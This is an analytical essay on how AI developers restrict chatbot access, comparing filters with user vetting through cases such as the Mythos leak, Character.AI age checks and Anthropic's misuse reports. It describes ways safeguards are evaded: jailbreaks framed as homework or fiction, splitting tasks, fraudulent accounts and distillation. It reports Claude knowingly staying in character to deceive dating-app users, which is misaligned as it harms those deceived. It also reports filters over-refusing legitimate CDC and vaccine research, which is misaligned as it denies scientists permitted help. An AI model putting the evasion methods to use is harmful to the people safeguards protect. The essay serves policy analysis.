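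A developer could have its chatbot decline to recommend a political party, but it would have to apply that rule consistently. The McGill political scientist Aengus Bridgman told a parliamentary committee that, during the recent Quebec election, ChatGPT switched from one day to the next between recommending a party and declining to (Global News, *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear*).

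### Retrieval, citations and "I don't know"

Developers can make a model rely less on what it learned in training. With retrieval, the product searches the web or a chosen set of documents and gives the model the relevant passages to answer from. If a deadline changes, someone can correct the document without retraining the model. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that professional fact-checkers had rated. The models did better when researchers gave them selected evidence.

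The accuracy of the answer then depends on the documents. Most Quebec newsrooms had blocked chatbots from collecting their articles, which news publishers often do over payment and permission. Researchers told the committee that in the last three weeks of the campaign, 39% of ChatGPT's voting advice came from an error-filled hobby website that its owner had built with AI. Nobody had intended ChatGPT to rely on that site. In Britain, ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC in any of the news answers a think tank examined, while Google's AI Overviews used it in 52.5%, according to City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources*. Publishers' blocks and licensing deals had apparently determined much of what each chatbot could use.

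A model can also misuse good documents. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checker Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. One question was how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals to get 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the result still included the arrivals of 1 August, as TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* explains. The chatbots were usually right, though some gave different answers to the same question on different days.

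Citations let users check an answer if the cited source supports the answer and users read the source. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as fact. Its link led to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information. Even an accurate citation may lead to a poor source. In Forum AI's May study, 35% of answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled media, such as Russia's RT. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to the links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

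The developer can also train the chatbot to say "I don't know" when its confidence is low. Suppose it has 95% confidence in its answers to 600 questions and 60% confidence in its answers to another 400, and its accuracy matches its confidence. If it answers every question, it gives 810 right answers and 190 wrong ones. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 75%, it gives only 30 wrong answers, but users lose 240 right ones.

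Current chatbots seldom decline to answer. In the broadcasters' study, they refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier test. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, found in 2026 that chatbots rarely said they didn't know the answer to questions about public services and tried to answer every query, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

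Abstention works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a measurement of GPT-4 in which confidence matched accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards, so post-training can make confidence a worse guide. Abstention also doesn't help much when the facts have changed. On 15 September DeepSeek told Full Fact that Keir Starmer was still Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. A model trained on thousands of documents calling Starmer prime minister may give that answer with high confidence. To answer correctly, it has to recognise that the answer may have changed and look up the current prime minister.

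### Who answers for a wrong statement

An organisation may have to pay for its chatbot's errors. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after their grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada refused Moffatt the refund because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

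Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. According to the decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer and lost money. Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

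The chatbot's answer had included a link to the page with the correct policy. Rivers did not accept this as a defence, because customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more trustworthy than another. On that reasoning, a company can't pass responsibility to its users just by adding citations.

Business Law Today points out that the ruling has limited authority because it came from a tribunal, not a court. Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model. Rivers applied a standard of reasonable care, not perfection, so a company that had tested its chatbot and promptly corrected known errors might have a better defence. An airline can also restrict its chatbot to quoting the airline's policy pages, an option that the developer of a general assistant doesn't have.

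## Ways of restricting who uses a chatbot and for what

An airline that lets its chatbot quote only the airline's policy pages reduces what can go wrong without changing the underlying model. A developer can also restrict who uses a model and for what, as long as it keeps the model on its own servers. Users then work with the model through the developer's interface and never receive a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave this approach its name.

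### Rules about people as well as text

A model's weights are information that people can copy and share, but they are also a tool when run on the right computer. Shevlane compares access to this tool with a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

Developers can rarely publish just enough information to allow the good uses of a chatbot and prevent the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online had the complete chatbot, and nobody else could use it.

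A developer that hosts its model can set rules about who uses it and for what. To prevent its use for medical diagnosis, for example, the developer could remove medical texts from the training data or turn away customers who plan to build diagnostic tools. When OpenAI offered GPT-3, a forerunner of the ChatGPT models, it generally allowed uses such as extracting keywords, banned others such as spam, and judged sensitive ones case by case. A single spam message can look just like an honest advertisement, but a company can recognise and block an account that requests thousands of such messages.

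Shevlane adds that these rules need protection, because users can escape all of them if they can retrain the model or train a copy on its answers.

The developer has five levers:

| What the developer limits | How it enforces the limit | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the system | Checks on identity, organisation or age | Sharing, borrowing or faking an identity |
| Which functions they get | Switches tied to the account, or refusals and classifiers | Another route to the same function, or a jailbreak |
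| The product they use it in | Fixed choices, approved documents or a single task | Leading the model away from its task |
| How much they may use it | Quotas, spending caps or time limits | Opening more accounts |
| Whether it offers the system at all | Withholding or withdrawing it | A leak, a break-in or a rival's product |

### Selected organisations: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations it had chosen, because it feared that the model's skill at finding software flaws would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. It gave the model to a group of large technology and security firms and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). These organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in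 their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic did not plan to make this version generally available.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The number of flaws is Anthropic's own figure, and it doesn't show whether the restriction kept other people out.

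The restriction had already failed at least once. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

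SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that Bloomberg's source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had detected no breach beyond them. The group reportedly still had access two weeks after the announcement. If so, Anthropic had either not noticed the group or not managed to block it.

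David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner firms probably had access. If 3,000 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of sharing it improperly, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If each person's chance is one in 10,000, the chance of a leak is 26%, rising to 70% if the programme grows to 12,000 people.

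Lindner's explanation doesn't quite fit this case, because the group reportedly got in through one of Anthropic's own contractors rather than a partner firm. A developer therefore has to consider its suppliers' staff as well as its customers'. The forum group's success is also weak evidence for Lindner's conclusion that China must already have breached the model.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers require good security from customers who get less restricted versions, and watch for access from unexpected places or unusual patterns of use. Such checks become harder as the number of customers grows. In an announcement dated 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cybersecurity tools, and that it can't examine that many as closely as it examined the first 50. It added that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other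 developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release. Seven days later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that it considered strong enough.

### Age checks at Character.AI

Character.AI is an app on which people create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, fictional characters or other figures. Several families sued the company, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and led some to take their own lives. In October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first and gradually lower the limit until that date. They could still use some other features, such as interactive stories.

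The company had received questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025). If the harm comes from months of attachment to a character, a filter that checks individual messages can't prevent it.

To enforce the ban, Character.AI needed to know its users' ages. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned that the service did not verify ages and that users could easily enter a false date of birth. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* explains that under the usual reading of the US children's privacy law, a service may accept a ticked box as confirmation of a user's age. For the ban, Character.AI planned to use its own age-checking tool and outside services such as Persona. If these left a user's age in doubt, it might ask for a face scan or government ID, according to TechBriefly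 (2025).

Even a fairly accurate tool would make many mistakes. SiliconANGLE estimated that the ban would remove about 10% of the app's 20 million users. If the tool misjudged 5% of both minors and adults, it would let 100,000 of the 2 million minors keep chatting and wrongly flag 900,000 of the 18 million adults. Those adults would make up almost a third of those flagged.

These error rates are invented, and the evidence about real errors is mostly anecdotal. PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that adults complained in November 2025 that Character.AI had warned them they would lose access to chat but gave them no way to prove their age. Some may have received only a general reminder that the company sent to many accounts, so the complaints are a poor guide to how often the tool was wrong.

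Teenagers can also evade stricter checks. Fortune (2026) reports that some have used make-up to pass age-verification technology. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), which studies technology policy, rates government ID as highly accurate, but notes that users can fake or borrow it and that many adults have none where it isn't compulsory. Whoever checks the ID also learns the user's identity and often their address. Some digital IDs reduce this intrusion with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing anything else. An adult might still register their own ID on a teenager's phone.

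The ban also ended a lot of creative use. According to Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, researchers analysed 2,236 posts by Character.AI users aged 13 to 17 and found that 59% of these users had created their own characters. One had written a three-book saga through conversations with characters. Others used favourite characters for comfort, which could be harmless or become the kind of attachment that worried the company. An age limit also leaves adults unprotected. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project said in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that adults too had proved susceptible to manipulation by such products.

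### A separate version for teenagers

OpenAI kept its teenage users but gave them a more restricted product. It launched ChatGPT for Teens on 19 August 2026 to filter out harmful content, such as material that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders. OpenAI automatically gives a teen account to registered users whom its system classifies as under 18, according to *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026).

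In October CCDH tested four teen accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old and linked to a parent's account. According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, the researchers asked the same 30 questions from each account, ten each on eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41%). They then spent up to 20 more minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often claiming to need the answer for homework or fiction, and the total rose to 98 (82%).

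OpenAI's alert system is supposed to warn a linked parent when a teenager may be at risk of self-harm. Two of the four parents' accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, and the other two never received one. OpenAI paused one of the teen accounts partway through the test. The company said it was reviewing the findings and argued that CCDH's method isn't applied consistently across AI products.

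The researchers had registered every user as 13, so errors in estimating age can't explain why OpenAI's chatbot gave many answers that CCDH considered harmful. The researchers chose difficult topics and judged the answers themselves, so the percentages don't estimate how often an ordinary teenager receives a harmful answer.

### Limiting functions: Meta, Astra and Grok

Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters until it had a revised version, but could keep using its general assistant, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. The block applied to users who had given a teenage date of birth and to users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software judged to be minors. Because the characters are a separate feature, Meta can turn them off for an account with ordinary software, and users can't restore them by rewording a prompt.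 But a teenager might still ask the assistant to play a similar character.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it kept the strongest cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. The same model can explain a security update and write an attack, so OpenAI has no separate attack-writing feature to switch off for everyone else. It depends instead on refusal training and classifiers, and someone who jailbreaks the public version might get help that OpenAI meant only for the testers. OpenAI's announcement doesn't show whether the restriction works. Testing that requires attacks on the public version, like those the UK institute used to break GPT-5.6's safeguards.

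xAI could switch off Grok's image generation and editing, but its first restriction was too narrow. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real women and children, the company limited these functions in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers. Free users could still edit images in the separate Grok app, and subscribers could still generate and edit them on X. Later that month, xAI announced that it would also stop subscribers from using Grok on X to put real people in revealing clothes.

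A subscription gives the company payment details, which may deter some abusers and help the police find others. But payment doesn't reveal what a user intends, as was the case with the paid accounts in GAO's tests.

### Narrower products

A developer or its customer can also build a product that limits what every user can do. A user of a general assistant can type anything. A 20-word message made from 5,000 common words has about 10⁷⁴ possible versions, and although most are nonsense, a developer can test only a tiny fraction of the rest. If a bank's app instead offers 30 buttons at each of three steps, users have 27,000 possible routes through it, and the bank can check them all.

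With a fixed menu, the user chooses a question and receives an answer that an employee has approved. The app may also use a language model to choose an approved answer to a typed question, in which case the worst mistake the model can make is to choose the wrong one. If the model writes its own answers from approved documents, it can still misread them.

In a product confined to one task, software can also restrict the form of the output. For example, a hospital's booking tool might accept only a date and a department from the model. Even if a user got the model to write instructions for a bomb, the tool would not display them. DeepMind gave users even less access when it first shared its AlphaFold 2 model's predictions of protein structures in the virus that causes COVID-19. Biologists received the predictions but could not query the model themselves.

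Instructions alone restrict a model less reliably. Shevlane describes a mathematics chatbot built on GPT-3. Its software placed three examples before each user's question. Two were mathematical questions with answers, and the third was a question about a US election that the chatbot declined to answer. The builder hoped that the model would continue the pattern. But the model still contained information about elections and many other subjects, so a user might get it to answer questions outside mathematics.

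Olson (2025), in *AI’s Next Smart Move Might Be Scrapping the Chatbot*, reports that some companies have stopped using chatbots because they were worried about liability and loss of control. Users could get a chatbot to go off topic even with guardrails. She suggests that these companies may be building safer and more focused products, though perhaps less impressive ones. Her column explains their motives, but finding out whether the new products went wrong less often would require comparing complaints or errors before and after the change.

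Restricting a chatbot to one subject may keep it away from explosives or election advice, but it does not make the chatbot's answers on that subject correct. New York City built a chatbot to advise business owners on the city's rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site, found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in the city. A menu of answers checked by the city's lawyers would have prevented these errors, but it would not have helped anyone whose question the lawyers had not foreseen.

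### Limits on the amount of use

A quota can slow down an attacker without anyone having to judge what a message means. If a company allows 20 attempts a day, the patient attacker in the earlier example needs 15 days to make 300 attempts, and the company may notice before then. With ten accounts, the attacker needs only a day and a half. A quota therefore depends on identity checks that make extra accounts hard to get. The Frontier Model Forum recommends such checks for versions with reduced safeguards. Shevlane points out that quotas also hinder people who want to train a copy of the model on its answers.

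Quotas can affect legitimate users more than attackers. A network administrator checking hundreds of servers may reach the daily limit before an intruder interested in only one does.

Character.AI's two-hour limit was meant to reduce the time teenagers spent with its characters. Once the company knew a user's age, it could enforce the limit by timing their use. But a harmful conversation can take much less than two hours, and a teenager who reaches the limit can open another app. The full ban followed within a month, leaving little time to find out whether the limit helped.

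### Withholding or withdrawing a system

A developer can also decide not to offer a system, or to offer it in stages. The Frontier Model Forum describes a release that starts with a small group under strict monitoring, then expands to verified businesses, researchers, and finally the public. The developer can look for problems at each stage, while withdrawing the system would still affect few users. Withdrawing a public product affects all its users, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 did.

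Withholding a model also works only for a limited time. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release their models without safeguards against misuse.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and said it would close its platform if it found no suitable buyer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The service kept running during the search. Closing it would not necessarily erase the records of users' conversations. The company's privacy policy allows it to disclose chat transcripts, voice recordings and images in connection with a sale, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. In November, a bidder offered $10 million for a package that includes the app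 and its users' chats, on condition that a court allows the chats to be transferred without asking users again, Brinsa reports. Users who give a developer personal information so that it can enforce its limits may therefore also have to trust the company's next owner.

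## Whether restricting access controls more than technical fixes

A developer could spend the same money on better filters or on checking more carefully who gets its model. The case for checking users has five premises:

1. Content safeguards, meaning refusal training and filters, fail against some determined users.
2. Whether an answer is harmful often depends on facts about the person asking that the text doesn't prove.
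3. Access rules can act on those facts.
4. Access rules fail less often than content safeguards, or do less damage when they fail.
5. The benefit that legitimate users lose is smaller than the harm the rules prevent.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, since GAO's investigators got past the safeguards on all four chatbots they tested. The other four premises are more doubtful.

### What the text of a request leaves out

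In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to prevent misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a dangerous attachment. The email may contain only a mention of an urgent deadline and a request to open the file. The danger is in the file, which the model does not have, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

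Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in other fields. Most questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary laboratory work. Someone who spreads disinformation can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

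Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used Claude to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and nobody could have told from a single conversation that the studio was deceiving its customers and charging them for it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

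The missing information can also lead a chatbot to refuse people it should help, as when Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. The Next Web gives no details of what they asked or how long the problem lasted. A forum post from May 2026, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, suggests how it might have happened. The pseudonymous user pell reported asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. A filter paused the chat and offered an older model, with a notice that the filter occasionally stopped safe conversations. This is one person's account, but a CDC scientist could have typed the same question, and a filter that checks only the question would treat both people the same way.

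A developer that can't tell who is asking has to choose between refusing more legitimate requests and answering more dangerous ones. Anthropic said it applies strict thresholds to dangerous biology requests even if that blocks some legitimate ones, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that its models shouldn't refuse too often, because that would block health researchers. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting on OpenAI. If a company knew which accounts belonged to the CDC, it could be strict with strangers and still answer the agency's scientists.

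### What a model can still infer

Models can sometimes infer a user's intent from a conversation. Claude, for example, refused most of the supposed teenagers who hinted at violence. Anthropic also describes an Iranian operator building tools to spy on other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten of the operator's direct, plainly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the operator divided the work into small web-development tasks.

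These cases suggest that the premise about missing facts applies mainly to careful people. Anthropic notes that someone who openly states a harmful purpose is probably not very sophisticated. Such people can still be dangerous. A teenager who plans a shooting in a rage may reveal his plan to a chatbot, and a model that detects it could refuse to help him without knowing his name.

Some requests can be judged harmful from their text alone. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user does with them. They originally made another for sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the person in the picture agreed. A developer can still refuse to produce any nude images, since its customers lose much less from that than from a refusal to write emails. In *AI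 Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to the essay that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, to be where attackers use a model's output. Their argument therefore doesn't lead directly to restrictions on access either. Discussing GAO's results, Homeland Security News Wire similarly argues that the harm from weak chatbot safeguards depends on the defences behind them, most of which are unfinished.

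They do see one advantage in a developer keeping its model on its own servers. The developer can review whole accounts, and an actual attack may later show what earlier requests were for. This review uses facts about the user without requiring proof of identity, but it usually catches people after they have received some of the answers they wanted.

### What an access check can establish

An access rule can act on a person's identity, employer, age, location or payment record. Some of these are good, though indirect, evidence of what the person intends. For example, a CDC scientist who asks about hantavirus during an outbreak almost certainly has a legitimate reason.

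Anthropic's report includes five biology cases in which a user's employment was much weaker evidence of what the work was for. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. In one case, a grant application proposed changes that could help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and evade the immune system. The application described the work as civilian research, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The research could have helped people develop vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. A check on the applicants could have confirmed that they were virologists without showing which purpose the research was for.

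Even the scientists may not know that they are working on weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that made biological weapons. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science and could have passed an interview about their intentions by answering honestly.

Some simpler facts, such as nationality, are also hard to check. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify nationality in real time when the US government imposed its export controls, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised Anthropic's customers to find out whether any foreign national could reach the models indirectly, and whether other providers were still sending requests to the models (Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

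Access rules work best when they depend on something a third party can vouch for, such as a job at a hospital. They help much less when the concern is what a qualified person intends to do.

### How access rules fail

The five biology cases also allow a rough comparison between an access rule and a filter. Anthropic does not offer Claude in certain countries, and all five cases involved people who had got round that rule.

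| Subject of the research | Rule on location | Biology classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Evaded | Blocked the requests that led to the investigation |
| Bird flu in mammals | Evaded | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
| Poxviruses and the immune system | Evaded | Let the work through |
| Compounds from animal venom | Evaded | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigned toxins | Evaded | Let most of the work through |

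The rule restricting access by location failed in all five cases, and the filter worked in two. But Anthropic could only find people who had got in, so anyone the rule kept out is missing from the table. A location check is also much weaker than a programme that examines each applicant. The filter only partly worked in the first case, because Claude later helped edit some of that group's research documents, which described the changes to the virus in more harmless terms.

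In the last two cases the classifier worked as Anthropic intended. It is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that in such fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. It would still filter the most dangerous content. The conclusion fits the cases, but Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so also has a commercial interest in tighter access rules. Its report describes no trial of such a programme.

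People who lose access often regain it. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the platform behind the chikungunya requests, but its operator was back within days under new identities. The Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train its own models. When Anthropic closed the accounts, Alibaba switched to another set. A criminal group that steals data for ransom used one stolen access key for about three weeks.

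Resellers cause a different problem because they separate the account from the person asking the questions. In the poxvirus case, one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, so even a perfect identity check would have identified only the reseller.

Restrictions on access to Anthropic's most powerful models have a better record, though not a perfect one. Members of an online forum, including one of Anthropic's contractors, gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced. In June an unnamed source told the news site Semafor that the US government suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). That report was unconfirmed. Anthropic's own report on activity it disrupted up to August says the company found no malicious use of any Mythos model and no attempts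 to copy one by collecting its answers. The restrictions may have worked, but Anthropic could also have missed some misuse or copying.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allow a closer comparison of filters and vetting than the tests by GAO, CCDH and the McGill researchers, which did not compare these methods on the same model. Anthropic relied mainly on filters for Fable 5 and on restricted access for Mythos 5. It reported no misuse of Mythos 5 and one case involving Fable 5, in which the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cybersecurity skills. The safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model.

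On this evidence, the filter did almost as well as the restriction. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only about two months by the end of August, and attackers had easier models to use. A fair test would give the same model to two similar groups, one with stricter filters and the other with stricter vetting, and count the successful attacks and the legitimate work blocked in each group.

It is also unclear whether failures of access restrictions or of technical safeguards do more damage. Every user can try a published universal jailbreak until the developer blocks it, whereas a stolen account helps only the people who share it, and the developer can close it. But developers often remove some filters for users they trust, so an intruder who takes over a trusted account may get more help than a jailbreak would provide.

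### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple model can show when each approach works better. The expected number of successful attacks is

users × malicious share × chance that each malicious user succeeds.

Suppose a million people want to use a chatbot and 100 of them are malicious. With the current filter, each malicious user has a 10% chance of succeeding within a year. The developer can either build a filter that cuts this chance to 1% or introduce vetting that lets through one in twenty malicious applicants. The vetting also excludes a tenth of legitimate applicants, who lack the right documents or give up on the forms.

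| Arrangement | Malicious users admitted | Chance that each succeeds | Expected attacks a year | Legitimate users turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present filter, open to all | 100 | 10% | 10 | 0 |
| Better filter, open to all | 100 | 1% | 1 | 0 |
| Present filter, with vetting | 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 99,990 |
| Better filter, with vetting | 5 | 1% | 0.05 | 99,990 |
| No filter, with vetting | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 99,990 |

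Vetting prevents half an attack a year more than the better filter, but it turns away almost 100,000 people. If the chatbot is worth £100 a year to each of them, the loss is about £10 million a year. Vetting is then the better choice only if an average attack does more than £20 million of damage. An attack with a biological weapon could easily do that, while a phishing email almost never would. Including the cost of the filter's mistakes, which this calculation leaves out, would make vetting look somewhat better.

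The last row matters because developers sometimes relax their filters for trusted users. Vetting without a filter leaves 4.5 attacks a year, fewer than with the present filter but more than with the better one. A relaxed filter may still be right for people whose work requires it, but then the vetting has to fail much less often than one time in twenty.

In the model, malicious users who pass the vetting are no more skilled than the rest, but people who can forge an identity may also be good at jailbreaks. If the five who pass each have a 50% chance of getting past the current filter, vetting leaves 2.5 attacks a year, more than the better filter would allow.

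It also ignores repeated attempts. An attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of beating a filter that fails once in 100 attempts, and a 26% chance of beating one that fails once in 1,000, so a filter that is ten times more reliable cuts this attacker's chance of success less than fourfold. Repeated attempts also weaken vetting. If each false application has a one in 20 chance of success, a person who submits 14 is more likely than not to get in. Alibaba's thousands of accounts suggest that a large organisation could submit far more.

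### What defenders and scientists lose

A restriction may turn away people who would have prevented the harm. The security experts who signed the open letter about Fable 5 in June 2026 made this objection. An attacker needs to find only one unrepaired flaw, while every organisation has to repair its own systems.

The government first allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 only for US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Semafor reported that there were more than 100 of them, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*. Such a list could include a power company but not the network administrator at a small firm, who is less able to hire a specialist.

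The experts also argue that rival models could find software flaws, which weakens their point about defenders. If those models were nearly as good as Fable 5, defenders lost little when it disappeared. If they were much worse, the order deprived attackers of a valuable tool too. In that case, restricting a model can be a mistake only if defenders would have made better use of it than attackers. They might, because a flaw stays fixed once a defender repairs it, but many organisations take months to install repairs.

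Restricting biological data could also slow research, Axios warns in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Guerra, an expert in the article, says the data is open because people use it to make discoveries and save lives. He proposes tiers, so that only legitimate scientists could use the data most open to misuse and everything else would stay public. A developer could do the same with a chatbot by offering most of biology to everyone and vetting only the people who want to work on enhancing dangerous viruses. In the toy model, most of the 99,990 legitimate users would then lose nothing, because they never ask about the restricted subjects.

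### Who decides

Whoever grants access to a model gains power over everyone who wants to use it. Anthropic chose the first organisations to receive Mythos Preview, and two months later the US government was deciding who could regain access to Mythos 5. A software company on such a list can find flaws in its products before attackers do, while a smaller competitor left off the list has to wait.

The gatekeepers can also disagree about how the technology should be used. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* describes a dispute in which Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and broad domestic surveillance. The Pentagon and the Trump administration answered that a private company's rules shouldn't constrain military policy. People who don't trust a company to make such decisions may not trust the government either. Published criteria and a right of appeal would limit the gatekeeper's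 discretion but would also slow approvals.

A filter gives its developer power too, because the developer decides which subjects it blocks. But a filter that applies the same rule to everyone makes it harder to favour a friend or punish a critic.

Restrictions can also limit free expression. Jacob Mchangama objected to the political pressure on Google over Gemma, and such pressure works more easily on a company that can already decide who may use its model. Identity checks could also discourage people from asking about a disease, an abortion or a banned political party, because the company would know who had asked. Some governments would value records of who asked what. Anthropic found a contractor, probably working for Chinese government clients, who used Claude to monitor dissidents. It also found a consultant building a system for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million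 SIM cards.

Access rules may also exclude the wrong people. Anthropic's policy on supported regions bars ordinary Iranians from using Claude, including those who oppose their government. Two units linked to Iran's security agencies still used Claude to build surveillance tools, running 16 accounts between them. Organisations with money and technical staff are usually better than ordinary citizens at getting round such rules.

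### How long a restriction lasts

A developer can restrict access to its own model but not to its competitors' models, and Anthropic expected many competitors to match Mythos within a year. If one of them publishes its model's weights, people whom Anthropic turned away can download that model and remove its safeguards.

Copying may shorten that time. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says Alibaba used such material to help train its Qwen models. Some Qwen models are open-weight. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model another company distils from it, and that such a model can gain dangerous abilities even if the copied answers contain little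 about dangerous subjects.

Users can also switch to another product straight away. The platform in the chikungunya case automatically sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. The Malian system ran on models installed on local computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who had designed it with Claude's help.

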